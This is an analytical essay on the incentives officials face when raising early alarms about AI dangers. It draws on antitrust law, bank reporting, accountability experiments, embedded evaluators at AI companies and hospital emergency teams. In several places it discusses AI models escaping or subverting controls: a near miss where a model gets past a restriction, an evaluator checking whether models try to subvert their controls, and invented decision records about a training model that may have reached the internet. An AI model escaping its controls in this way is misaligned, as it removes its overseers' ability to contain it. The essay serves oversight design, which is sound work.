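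An AI version would suit near misses such as a model that briefly gets past a restriction. But confidentiality would be harder to preserve. Thousands of pilots might have flown a given approach, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a technical description could be enough to identify one. The exclusions would also need rewriting. Aviation leaves accidents out because investigators examine them anyway, but AI has no standing body that does the same.

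### The lawsuit over slowing down together

Companies that learn of a danger may want to pause together, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. Suppose an executive loses 10 units from a needless pause (F) if the company pauses alone, but only 2 if every company pauses. In both cases, the executive loses 12 units from failing to pause when the danger is real (M). The executive then does better by pausing once the probability of danger exceeds a threshold of 45% for pausing alone, or 14% for a joint pause. If the risk of lawsuits over a joint pause adds 6 units to F, F rises to 8 and the threshold to 40%, which removes most of the advantage of pausing together.

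The legal risk comes from section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists a pause once models cross a safety threshold as a useful form of cooperation, but also lists restrictions on output as an antitrust concern. He argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating, even if they would win.

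Safety can be a weak legal defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that bidding on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, which it regarded as a question for Congress.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging." He also asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI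 and Google responded favourably the same day.

Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Four people who pay for chatbots sued the four companies on September 18. They want triple damages and an injunction, and they hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that a product is worth less if it improves more slowly than it would have under competition. They object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption.

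The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It also uses the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

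The plaintiffs may have trouble proving an agreement, since rivals are free to reach the same opinion and say so in public. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs, but several weeks of work on safety could have happened without any deal about speed. Even if the case fails, executives have learned that asking for legal protection can be used as evidence against them. It is now more cautious for them to avoid discussing either the danger or the law in public, although early warning requires that discussion.

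### What a waiver would have to cover

When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption for safety work but welcomed guidance from regulators. Some thought existing law could already distinguish genuine safety work from a cartel. One said industries had long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications." Another feared that if agencies accepted safety as an excuse for suppressing competition, they would soon have to accept other social goals too. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

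The panel's preferred remedy would not have prevented the September suit. In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge their plan, and the Federal Trade Commission can give similar advice. Neither stops a subscriber from suing. The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that they were still working on new ones. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, is more optimistic and thinks companies already have several ways to work together on safety, with varying degrees of protection. That is probably true of joint testing, but much less so of a joint halt.

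To make a joint pause legally safe, Congress would have to bar private and state suits as well as federal ones. The waiver would need to cover sharing evidence of a particular danger, agreeing to stop specified work, and checking that the other parties have stopped. It should exclude prices, customers, wages and product plans, which executives don't need to discuss to halt a training run.

Felstead suggests borrowing from existing laws on information sharing and joint research. One of these, from 1984, limits companies' antitrust liability to actual damages instead of triple damages if they notify the government of a research venture. The Defense Production Act, which is closer to an emergency power, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. Federal officials attend the companies' meetings. The government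 used the act in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of masks and other medical equipment.

A waiver could also make a pause too attractive. Training a new model is extremely expensive, and subscribers keep paying for the old one. If all the leading developers stop at once, each saves money without losing customers to the others. F is then negative because the companies gain from a pause even when there is no danger, so they would want to stop at any value of p. They could also use safety meetings to learn each other's schedules, or agree on standards that only a large company can afford.

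Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant the antitrust exemption. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the safety conversations in Amodei's essay.

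A time limit would address part of this objection. If a pause ends after 30 days unless a government body has seen the evidence and extends the pause, the companies can save only a month's spending. Requiring them to say beforehand what kind of finding justifies a pause would also make it harder to invent a danger at a convenient moment.

The alternative is for a law to set the pace, so that each company obeys the government and none needs an agreement with its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, moves in that direction by outlining legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving their successors. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the accord that AI executives signed with President Trump on September 29 as voluntary. The accord does not have the effect of such a law, and presidential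 approval doesn't prevent private antitrust suits.

### The "crying wolf" model

If an institution protects the official in the worked example so completely that F falls to 0, the threshold also falls to 0, and the official has an incentive to raise alarms even below society's threshold of 2%.

American banks are in nearly this position. They must send the government a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a customer is laundering money. Federal law protects them from lawsuits by customers they report, and some courts have held that the protection applies even to a bank that did not report in good faith. A bank that fails to report can face a heavy fine, but nobody fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer. The examples in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) include fines of $25 million for Riggs Bank and $50 million for AmSouth for failing to report.

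In Takáts's formal model, a transaction is money laundering with probability α. The bank monitors it and sees either a high signal (it looks suspicious) or a low one. The signal is right with probability δ. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction. The government sees only whether the bank reported it, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

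By Bayes' rule, the probability of laundering after a high signal is

αδ / (1 − α − δ + 2αδ)

and after a low signal it is

α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ)

If α = 1% and δ = 90%, a high signal means an 8.3% chance of laundering and a low signal about a 0.11% chance. Suppose a report costs the bank $50 to prepare and the government uncovers 5% of the laundering that banks fail to report. (These values are invented, and Takáts lets the government adjust its effort, which is fixed here for simplicity.) The bank reports when the expected fine is more than $50. After a high signal, the expected fine is 8.3% × 5% × the fine, so the bank reports if the fine is above $12,000. After a low signal, it reports only if the fine is above $892,000.

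| Fine for an unreported case | What the bank reports | Chance that a reported transaction is laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Below $12,000 | Nothing | No reports |
| $12,000 to $892,000 | Transactions with a high signal | 8.3% |
| Above $892,000 | Every transaction | 1% |

With a fine in the middle range, the reports are informative. Investigators who have time to examine 5,000 of them will find about 417 cases of laundering. If the fine is higher still, the bank reports everything, and investigators who examine 5,000 reports will find 50 cases, as many as if they had picked transactions at random.

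The bank in the model is honest and has good information, but it can report only that something is suspicious, not how suspicious it is. Each weak report therefore makes the strong ones harder to find, and this does not hurt the bank that sends it.

Takáts concludes that the fine should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate a more harmful crime harder, which already increases a bank's chance of being caught. In the example, if the government uncovered 10% of unreported laundering instead of 5%, a fine of $446,000 would be enough to make the bank report everything. A legislature that raises the fine at the same time pushes banks further towards useless reports. On this view, legislators writing a law on AI incidents should be wary of enormous penalties for failing to report, even when the incidents are severe.

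### What happened to bank reports

The American record up to the mid-2000s fits the model. Fines rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks filed more reports. Money-laundering prosecutions fell, even though the estimated amount of laundering was stable. Regulators complained of "defensive filing," and one bank reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, by mistake. The fall in prosecutions is at best suggestive, since investigators had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

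Banks filed about 81,000 reports in 1997, the system's first full year. In the 2023 fiscal year, the Treasury's financial crimes unit received about 4.6 million, though that figure also includes reports from casinos, brokers and money transmitters. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks and wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 of these banks around 2017 and found that law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of their reports. That figure probably understates the reports' usefulness, because investigators can search the database years later without contacting the bank. Regulators have begun to reduce the burden on banks, for instance with guidance in 2025 on recording decisions not to report.

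The United States and Europe both moved from fixed reporting rules to a system in which banks judge the risk themselves, partly to reduce the number of reports. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that the number of reports fell and their quality improved in the Netherlands, but the opposite happened in most other countries.

Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference largely to legal culture. Dutch regulators and banks tend to settle what they expect of each other informally, whereas American ones rely on harsh penalties and litigation. A Dutch bank therefore has less to fear if a reasonable judgment turns out to be wrong. They doubt that the United States could simply lower its fines, because deterrence is so deeply rooted in its legal system.

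The Dutch advantage in numbers did not last. By 2022 Dutch institutions were reporting roughly 1.9 million unusual transactions a year, many of them under fixed rules. But a specialised unit examines the reports before the police see them, and that year it classed only about 92,000 transactions as suspicious, so detectives were spared most of the volume.

### Wider duties to report child abuse

Every American state requires certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse. The law protects those who report in good faith and can punish those who stay silent, so these professionals have much the same incentives as banks. About 18 states extend the duty to every adult.

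Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017), in *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse*, used national data from 2013 to compare states that required everyone to report suspected child abuse with states that did not. States with the universal requirement did not confirm physical abuse at a higher rate, and each report was less likely to lead to a confirmed case. The comparison covers a single year, and states differ in how they investigate and what they count as confirmed, so the wider duty may not explain these results.

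Pennsylvania lengthened its list of mandatory reporters and raised the penalties for not reporting after the conviction of Jerry Sandusky, a university football coach who had abused boys for years while colleagues failed to report him to the authorities. Reports rose from about 29,300 in 2014 to 40,600 in 2015, and substantiated reports rose from about 3,300 to 4,200. Roughly 8% of the additional reports were substantiated, compared with 11% of all reports in 2014.

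Those additional reports were weaker, as Takáts would predict, but they still had real value. Some of the increase came from a broader legal definition of abuse that took effect at the same time. The larger problem was congestion on the abuse hotline. The state's auditor general found that about 42,000 calls, more than a fifth of the total, went unanswered in 2015. Callers with strong evidence were as likely to give up as those with a vague suspicion.

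The share of reports that prove correct can fall without people reporting too much. If 8% of the additional reports proved correct, that would still be four times society's 2% threshold for a brief restriction. The additional reports become harmful when they take up time that reviewers need for better ones, which depends on how many reviewers are available.

### Ways to discourage weak reports

Penalties for bad faith are the least controversial remedy. They deter a rival who invents a danger or an employee who forges evidence. They would hardly reduce the number of weak reports from American banks, which file them honestly. SB 53's requirement of reasonable cause goes further, since a sincere belief alone does not protect an employee who reports to the attorney general. But employees then have to guess what a court will later think reasonable, and cautious ones will stay silent.

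Takáts would also charge banks a small fee for each report. Suppose the fine in the example is $2 million, so the bank reports everything. The expected fine for not reporting a low-signal transaction is about $112. A $100 fee would raise the cost of a report from $50 to $150, making it cheaper to leave that transaction out. The bank would still report a high-signal transaction, because the expected fine for not reporting it is over $8,000. Regulators therefore have a wide margin for error in setting the fee.

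A fee suits a bank or an AI company that files many reports, but it would be perverse to charge an employee who is already risking a career. Individuals could instead be required to spend an hour filling out a form with what they saw, when they saw it, and what else might explain it. This filters out idle suspicions and gives investigators something to check.

Screening makes the recipient responsible for sorting warnings. It doesn't change the reporter's threshold, so early and uncertain warnings still come in, and it prevents weak ones from disrupting anyone. NASA's analysts and the Dutch financial unit both screen reports this way. But screeners can also be blamed, and one who discards a warning that proves correct will be easier to identify than one who passes along too many. An agency that screens reports about AI would need enough technical staff to read them within hours, or the reports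 would wait at the agency instead of with investigators.

Publishing how often each source's reports prove correct would help officials decide whom to take seriously. A track record takes many reports to establish, so this could work for companies and the independent evaluators inside them, but not for an employee who reports only once. A score based only on accuracy would also penalize companies that report dangers early, on weak evidence, compared with those that wait until they are nearly certain.

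The remedy for that is to have sources attach a probability to each report instead of just labeling it "suspicious." Officials can then sort the urgent reports from the doubtful ones, which removes the assumption that Takáts's result depends on. They can also score a source on whether about one in twenty of its 5% warnings comes true. A common method sets the penalty for each report as the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the danger was real and 0 if not. Over many reports, a source gets the lowest average penalty by stating what it believes. If the true probability is 5%, a source that reports 40% has an expected penalty of 0.17 per report, compared with 0.05 for one that reports 5%.

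## Written records of the reasoning, made at the time

The probability attached to a warning and the reasons for an official's decision are useful to reviewers only if nobody can change them once the outcome is known. A record written when the official decides preserves both, and it can cover decisions to wait as well as decisions to escalate.

An official keeping a contemporaneous record can simply write that there were two hours to decide, that the danger seemed 5% likely, and that a short pause seemed worth it. A secretary usually writes up minutes after the meeting, and the members correct them, sometimes knowing by then how things turned out. The minutes of the L'Aquila commission's meeting date from after the earthquake. A press statement gives the reasons an organisation wants the public to hear, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department did not publish even those. The official's record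 also doesn't have to prove that a system is safe enough for a particular use, as a safety case does with a structured argument backed by evidence, which developers write to show that they may go ahead.

### How a record changes the threshold

The official in the worked example starts with an F of 4, an M of 6 and a threshold of 40%. Suppose the official must write down reasons for either choice. A false alarm with sound reasons on file attracts half as much blame as before, so F falls to 2. A missed warning with no reasons on file is harder to excuse, so M rises to 10. The threshold falls to 2/(2 + 10), or 17%.

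That result depends on how reviewers treat a written reason for waiting. If they accept any well-written reason, the official can halve the blame for both mistakes, which puts the threshold back at 40%. Reviewers therefore have to compare the probability in the record with society's threshold for the step being considered. An official who recorded a 10% chance of danger but decided against a brief restriction with a 2% threshold has no defence.

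An official who foresees this can write 1% instead. One dishonest estimate is hard to catch, because dangers with a 1% probability occasionally turn out to be real. Understating the danger becomes riskier if a colleague must write down a separate estimate before seeing the official's. If a safety engineer put the danger at 10% the same evening, the official will have to explain the difference.

### Experiments on judging the process or the outcome

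American intelligence agencies took the blame for missing the September 2001 attacks, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. Both failures led to calls for more accountability. In response, a National Academies volume on intelligence analysis argued that accountability is "no panacea" because its effects on judgment vary so much with its design.

In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people for probability judgments. Some participants expected an interview about how they had reached their answers, while others had no interview but could earn money for accuracy. Those who expected the interview gave better-calibrated probabilities, so events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. One explanation, reported in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014),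 is that people who answer for results become so anxious that their thinking turns rigid, while people who know that a defensible method will protect them can attend to the evidence. The review also cites an experiment in which process accountability made people less willing to keep investing in a failing choice. A manager who has already used months of computing time on a training run faces a similar temptation to continue.

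These benefits appear under fairly narrow conditions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience. The audience should care about accuracy and method, and its own views should be unknown. If people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with working managers by Brown (1999), found that accountability affected departments differently and could lead managers to favour information their own colleagues would accept over the most accurate information. If a manager at an AI company writes records for a chief executive who is known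 to hate delays, the manager will find reasons to continue.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock also doubt that the laboratory results carry over to offices. Most experimenters deliberately did not tell participants what counted as a good method, so participants looked for one that could satisfy anybody. Employees usually know which procedure their superiors approve of. They can avoid blame by following it and documenting that they did, even if the procedure is defective.

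Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, tested this with a prediction task in which people could err by following the rules too closely or by straying too far from them. Participants held accountable for their process conformed too much, while those held accountable for their outcomes deviated too much. For AI emergencies, this suggests that a duty to keep records could make officials handle listed dangers reliably but respond slowly to others. The researchers looked to group norms to offset these tendencies. At an AI company, that might mean managers openly praising a colleague who records a danger the form doesn't cover.

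Harder tasks also seem to weaken the benefit. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga found that process accountability improved judgment when each clue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others, as is often the case with evidence about an AI system. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017), Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen found no effect.

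The best evidence for outcome accountability comes from a much longer study, conducted during a ten-month forecasting tournament. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. Those accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process. But they made many forecasts, so good and bad luck could cancel out. An official may face only one serious AI emergency in a career, and a single outcome reveals little about the quality of the decision. It makes sense to judge that official on reasoning, and to judge analysts who estimate dangers every week on accuracy.

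### Whether reviewers can ignore the result

A record helps only if reviewers can judge the decision as if they did not know the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with a scenario in which a city could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of the participants who decided in advance, 24% thought the city should pay. Others saw the same evidence about the risk but were also told that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them judged the city negligent. Warning them about hindsight made no real difference.

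So giving reviewers the original evidence is not enough. Arkes and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, had more success in reducing the bias. They asked neuropsychologists who had read a case and already knew the diagnosis to give one reason why each possible diagnosis might have been correct. An official who writes down the best argument for the rejected option gives reviewers similar material, which is a good reason to include dissent in a record. But neither experiment gave participants the decision-maker's own estimate or reasons, so it is only a plausible guess that such a record would help.

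A safer method is to have reviewers grade a decision before they learn its outcome. That is impossible after a famous disaster, but an agency could do it with a sample of its ordinary decisions. Reviewers used to grading this way may also be fairer when they do know the outcome.

### Decision logs and the notes that banks need not write

British police, fire and ambulance commanders use a shared decision model at major incidents. They gather information, assess the risks, consider their powers and policies, identify options, then act and review. A trained "loggist" may sit beside a commander and write down each decision and the reasons for it, leaving the commander free to run the response. Inquiries can read the log afterwards.

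The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, states in its risk principles that reviewers should judge risky decisions "by the quality of the decision making, not by the outcome." It leaves officers to decide whether a decision needs a written record, depending on how likely and how serious the possible harm is. Evidence that these records make commanders act earlier is hard to find. The promise about how decisions will be reviewed still matters, because an officer who expects reviewers to look only at the result gains little by writing down the reasoning.

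In October 2025, by contrast, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit and the banking agencies told banks that they need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. If a bank chooses to document one, a short statement will usually be enough.

The earlier example of a bank monitoring transactions shows why this was sensible. A report costs the bank $50. With a fine of $100,000 for unreported laundering, the expected fine for not reporting a harmless-looking transaction is about $6, so the bank doesn't report it. If the bank also had to spend $60 documenting that decision, not reporting would cost about $66, and the bank would save money by filing a useless report.

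An AI agency would have the same problem if its officials had to justify every hour of inaction. It could avoid this by requiring them to record their reasons for waiting only when a notification trigger has fired or someone has formally proposed a higher level of response. In Valencia, that rule would have required a record at 5:15 p.m., when Jorge Suárez says he first proposed a phone alert.

### When committee members know that others will read their words

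The US Federal Reserve offers an unusually clear test of how publicity affects deliberation. Its staff taped the meetings of the committee that sets interest rates, and members believed that the staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed disclosed that it had kept transcripts going back to the 1970s. It soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the recordings would be erased with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

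*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to sort the transcripts by topic and compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, with experienced ones. The newer members came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more data when they discussed the economy. When they discussed what the committee should do, they covered fewer topics and engaged less with their colleagues. By the study's measure of influence, the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

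The trade-off from publicity may be worse for an emergency committee. Its members have little time to prepare, so publicity does less to improve their preparation, and it may discourage a lone dissenter who is the only person to have noticed the danger. Having members write down their estimates before the discussion would help here too, because nobody would yet know what the chair thought. The Bank of England adopted another compromise after a 2014 review. It publishes transcripts of its decision meetings after eight years but keeps the earlier, more exploratory discussion private.

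### Records that a court could obtain

Candid records can also be used against the people who write them. A company's lawyers will point out that a note putting the risk of disaster at 5% could be the main exhibit in a lawsuit if the company went ahead. Employees may respond by writing records meant to look good in court, saying that every risk was "carefully considered," or by moving candid discussion to their phones. During the pandemic, a senior Scottish civil servant reminded colleagues in a group chat that freedom of information law covered their messages and told them to know where the "clear chat" button was. The UK's Covid inquiry later made the exchange public.

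If litigation risk added 2 units to F in the example with records, F would return to 4. With M at 10, the threshold would be 29%, so the official would lose about half the improvement.

Delayed release reduces embarrassment, since the official may have retired by the time anyone reads the record, but it doesn't stop a court from demanding the document sooner. A sealed deposit prevents anyone from secretly altering the record later to make it look better. The official lodges a copy with an independent body on the day of the decision and can also publish its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing one word would change the string, so anyone can check that the record is the original without having read it beforehand.

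Only legal privilege, a rule that keeps material out of court, directly addresses the fear of lawsuits. American law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages. A 2005 law similarly protects hospitals' analyses of their own safety problems, but leaves patients' medical records open to the courts. The same division would suit AI emergencies. Courts could obtain the alerts, logs and test results, while the official's probability estimate and a colleague's dissent stayed out of civil suits. A public review body would need to see everything, and the privilege should lapse if the official invented evidence. Without these limits, a careless company could hide its mistakes by labelling them as reasoning.

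### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Outsiders have less reason to trust a record that an AI company writes, stores and summarises by itself. Since October 2026, six employees of METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, have worked inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what belongs in them.

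Redaction can remove most of the evidence a reader would want to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators shared their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, telling METR that the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know when they are relying on evidence they cannot see.

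Even so, the outsiders revealed something the public would have missed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A defensible summary can therefore omit the doubt that matters most for a trigger.

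METR had reviewed Anthropic's February report in the same way. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published its original review alongside the updated one and explained the differences, so readers could see how its opinion had changed. This is close to the kind of process accountability that the experiments support, because informed reviewers assessed written reasoning before any outcome could influence their judgement.

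OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

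*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which affect candour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the access that employees have.

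The fourth assessor, the research nonprofit Transluce, agrees that its access is not "employee-like." Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This works like a sealed deposit, because OpenAI's managers can't keep the findings from the committee that oversees them. But the committee belongs to the same organisation, so a public agency would be a more independent recipient.

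The announced projects concern models, tests and monitoring. A company could also let its assessors read the record of each decision to pause or continue on the day a manager makes it. The assessors could add their own probability estimate before anyone knew the outcome. They could also confirm the record's date, even if the company redacted every technical detail. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. A decision record would supply easily checked claims of this kind, such as the claim that a firewall log is complete.

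### Two model records

A useful record can fit on one page. A manager in a hurry can pause the training run first and dictate the entry within the hour, as long as any later additions have their own timestamps. Both examples below are invented and concern a model in training that may have reached the internet.

| | Decision to pause | Decision not to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:40 | 14:10 |
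| Evidence | Eleven attempts to contact an outside server. The firewall blocked ten, and the log of the eleventh is missing. | One attempt. The firewall blocked it, the log is complete, and the request matches a known software fault. |
| Probability that the model got out | 5% | 0.5% |
| Options | Continue; remove network tools; pause this run for 12 hours; stop all training | Continue; continue with closer monitoring; pause this run for 12 hours |
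| Decision and reason | Pause this run. The danger is above the 2% threshold for a brief pause, and nothing implicates the other runs. | Continue with closer monitoring. The danger is below the 2% threshold. |
| Dissent | The lead engineer suspects a logging fault, puts the danger at 1% and would continue. | A security analyst doubts the match with the known fault, puts the danger at 3% and would pause. |
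| Review | 14:40 the same day. The run resumes unless the manager renews the pause. | 18:10 the same day, or at once after a second attempt. |

Suppose society loses 1 from a needless pause and 49 from a missed danger. In the first case, the expected harm is 2.45 from continuing and 0.95 from pausing. In the second, it is about 0.25 from continuing and about 1 from pausing. Both decisions are therefore right if the manager's probabilities are reasonable.

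If the missing log was a disk error, the first manager raised a false alarm but can show why it was worth raising. If the model in the second case did escape, the manager's defence depends on whether the evidence supported an estimate of 0.5% better than the analyst's 3%. A reviewer would start with the supposed match to the known fault, because the manager and the analyst disagreed about it.

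## Small, reversible first steps under no-fault rules

In the first of the two model records, the manager paused one training run for 12 hours and let the others continue. If the danger proves unreal, that pause will have done far less damage than a halt to all training. Four questions help to judge how reversible a step like this is:

1. How fast can officials undo it?
2. How much does it cost while it lasts?
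3. Does it end by itself, or does somebody have to end it?
4. How much trust do people lose if it proves unnecessary?

A step can be slow to reverse even when undoing it only takes a message. On January 13, 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because nobody had prepared one.

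### Why a cheap step justifies an earlier alarm

In the worked example, a needless restriction does 4 units of damage to the official and 1 to society (F). Suppose a smaller step, such as a pause of a few hours, does a quarter of the damage and prevents the same harm. The official's F falls to 1 while M stays at 6, so the official's alarm threshold drops from 40% to 14%. Society's F falls to 0.25 while its M stays at 49, so its threshold drops from 2% to 0.5%.

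An official who orders the smaller step at a 1% chance of danger is therefore acting in society's interest, although ordering the full restriction at 1% would be reckless. If the probability of danger starts at 2% and doubles every week, the official now acts in just under three weeks instead of more than four, which is still too late for society.

A step can also be too small to be worth taking. If the pause prevents only a tenth of the harm, M falls to 0.6 for the official and 4.9 for society, so the official's threshold rises to about 63% and society's to 5%.

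### Hospital emergency teams

Since the 1990s, many hospitals have had a medical emergency team, which brings intensive-care skills to patients on ordinary wards. Any nurse may call the team when a patient shows one of the listed signs, such as an abnormal heart rate or blood pressure. Many lists also allow a call simply because the nurse is worried. The call is easy to reverse because the team can examine the patient and leave.

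The MERIT trial tested these teams in 23 Australian hospitals. Researchers randomly assigned 12 to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006, *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams*). Staff in the first group had four months of preparation, with lectures, posters and a list of the signs attached to their identity badges. The researchers then compared the two groups for six months.

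Staff called for emergency help 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with the new teams and 3.1 times in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial was probably too small to settle the matter. These events were rarer and varied more between hospitals than the researchers had expected, so they later estimated that the trial would have needed over 100 hospitals. Staff also often failed to call the team. Of the patients who showed a listed sign and later went to intensive care, the team had visited only 30%.

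Later studies are more encouraging but less rigorous. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that prepared for a year and then had 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, more than five times the MERIT rate. Long-term deaths fell. Tobin and Santamaria (2012), in *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality*, found fewer deaths across a group of Melbourne hospitals after the teams had run for two years. Neither study assigned hospitals at random, so other improvements in care may explain the results.

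Chen, Flabouris and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the MERIT data in *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* and found that hospitals with the most emergencies at the start improved the most after introducing a team. The teams may have caused this improvement, but a hospital that has had two unusually bad months tends to improve anyway.

### Why nurses did not call

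Many staff who fail to call have noticed the problem. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* summarises a study of missed calls at four Australian hospitals. About 69% of the staff involved had recognised that the patient met the criteria, and 76% were quite or very concerned. The most common reason for not calling was a feeling that the ward had the situation under control.

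*Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 18 interview and observation studies from seven countries. Nurses feared a reprimand or looking stupid. Some emergency teams asked nurses why they had called, and some ward doctors shouted at nurses for summoning outsiders to "my patient." But the rules also protected people who called. One participant at an Irish hospital said that someone who ignores the warning score takes the blame if things go wrong, "whereas, once you call you're protected."

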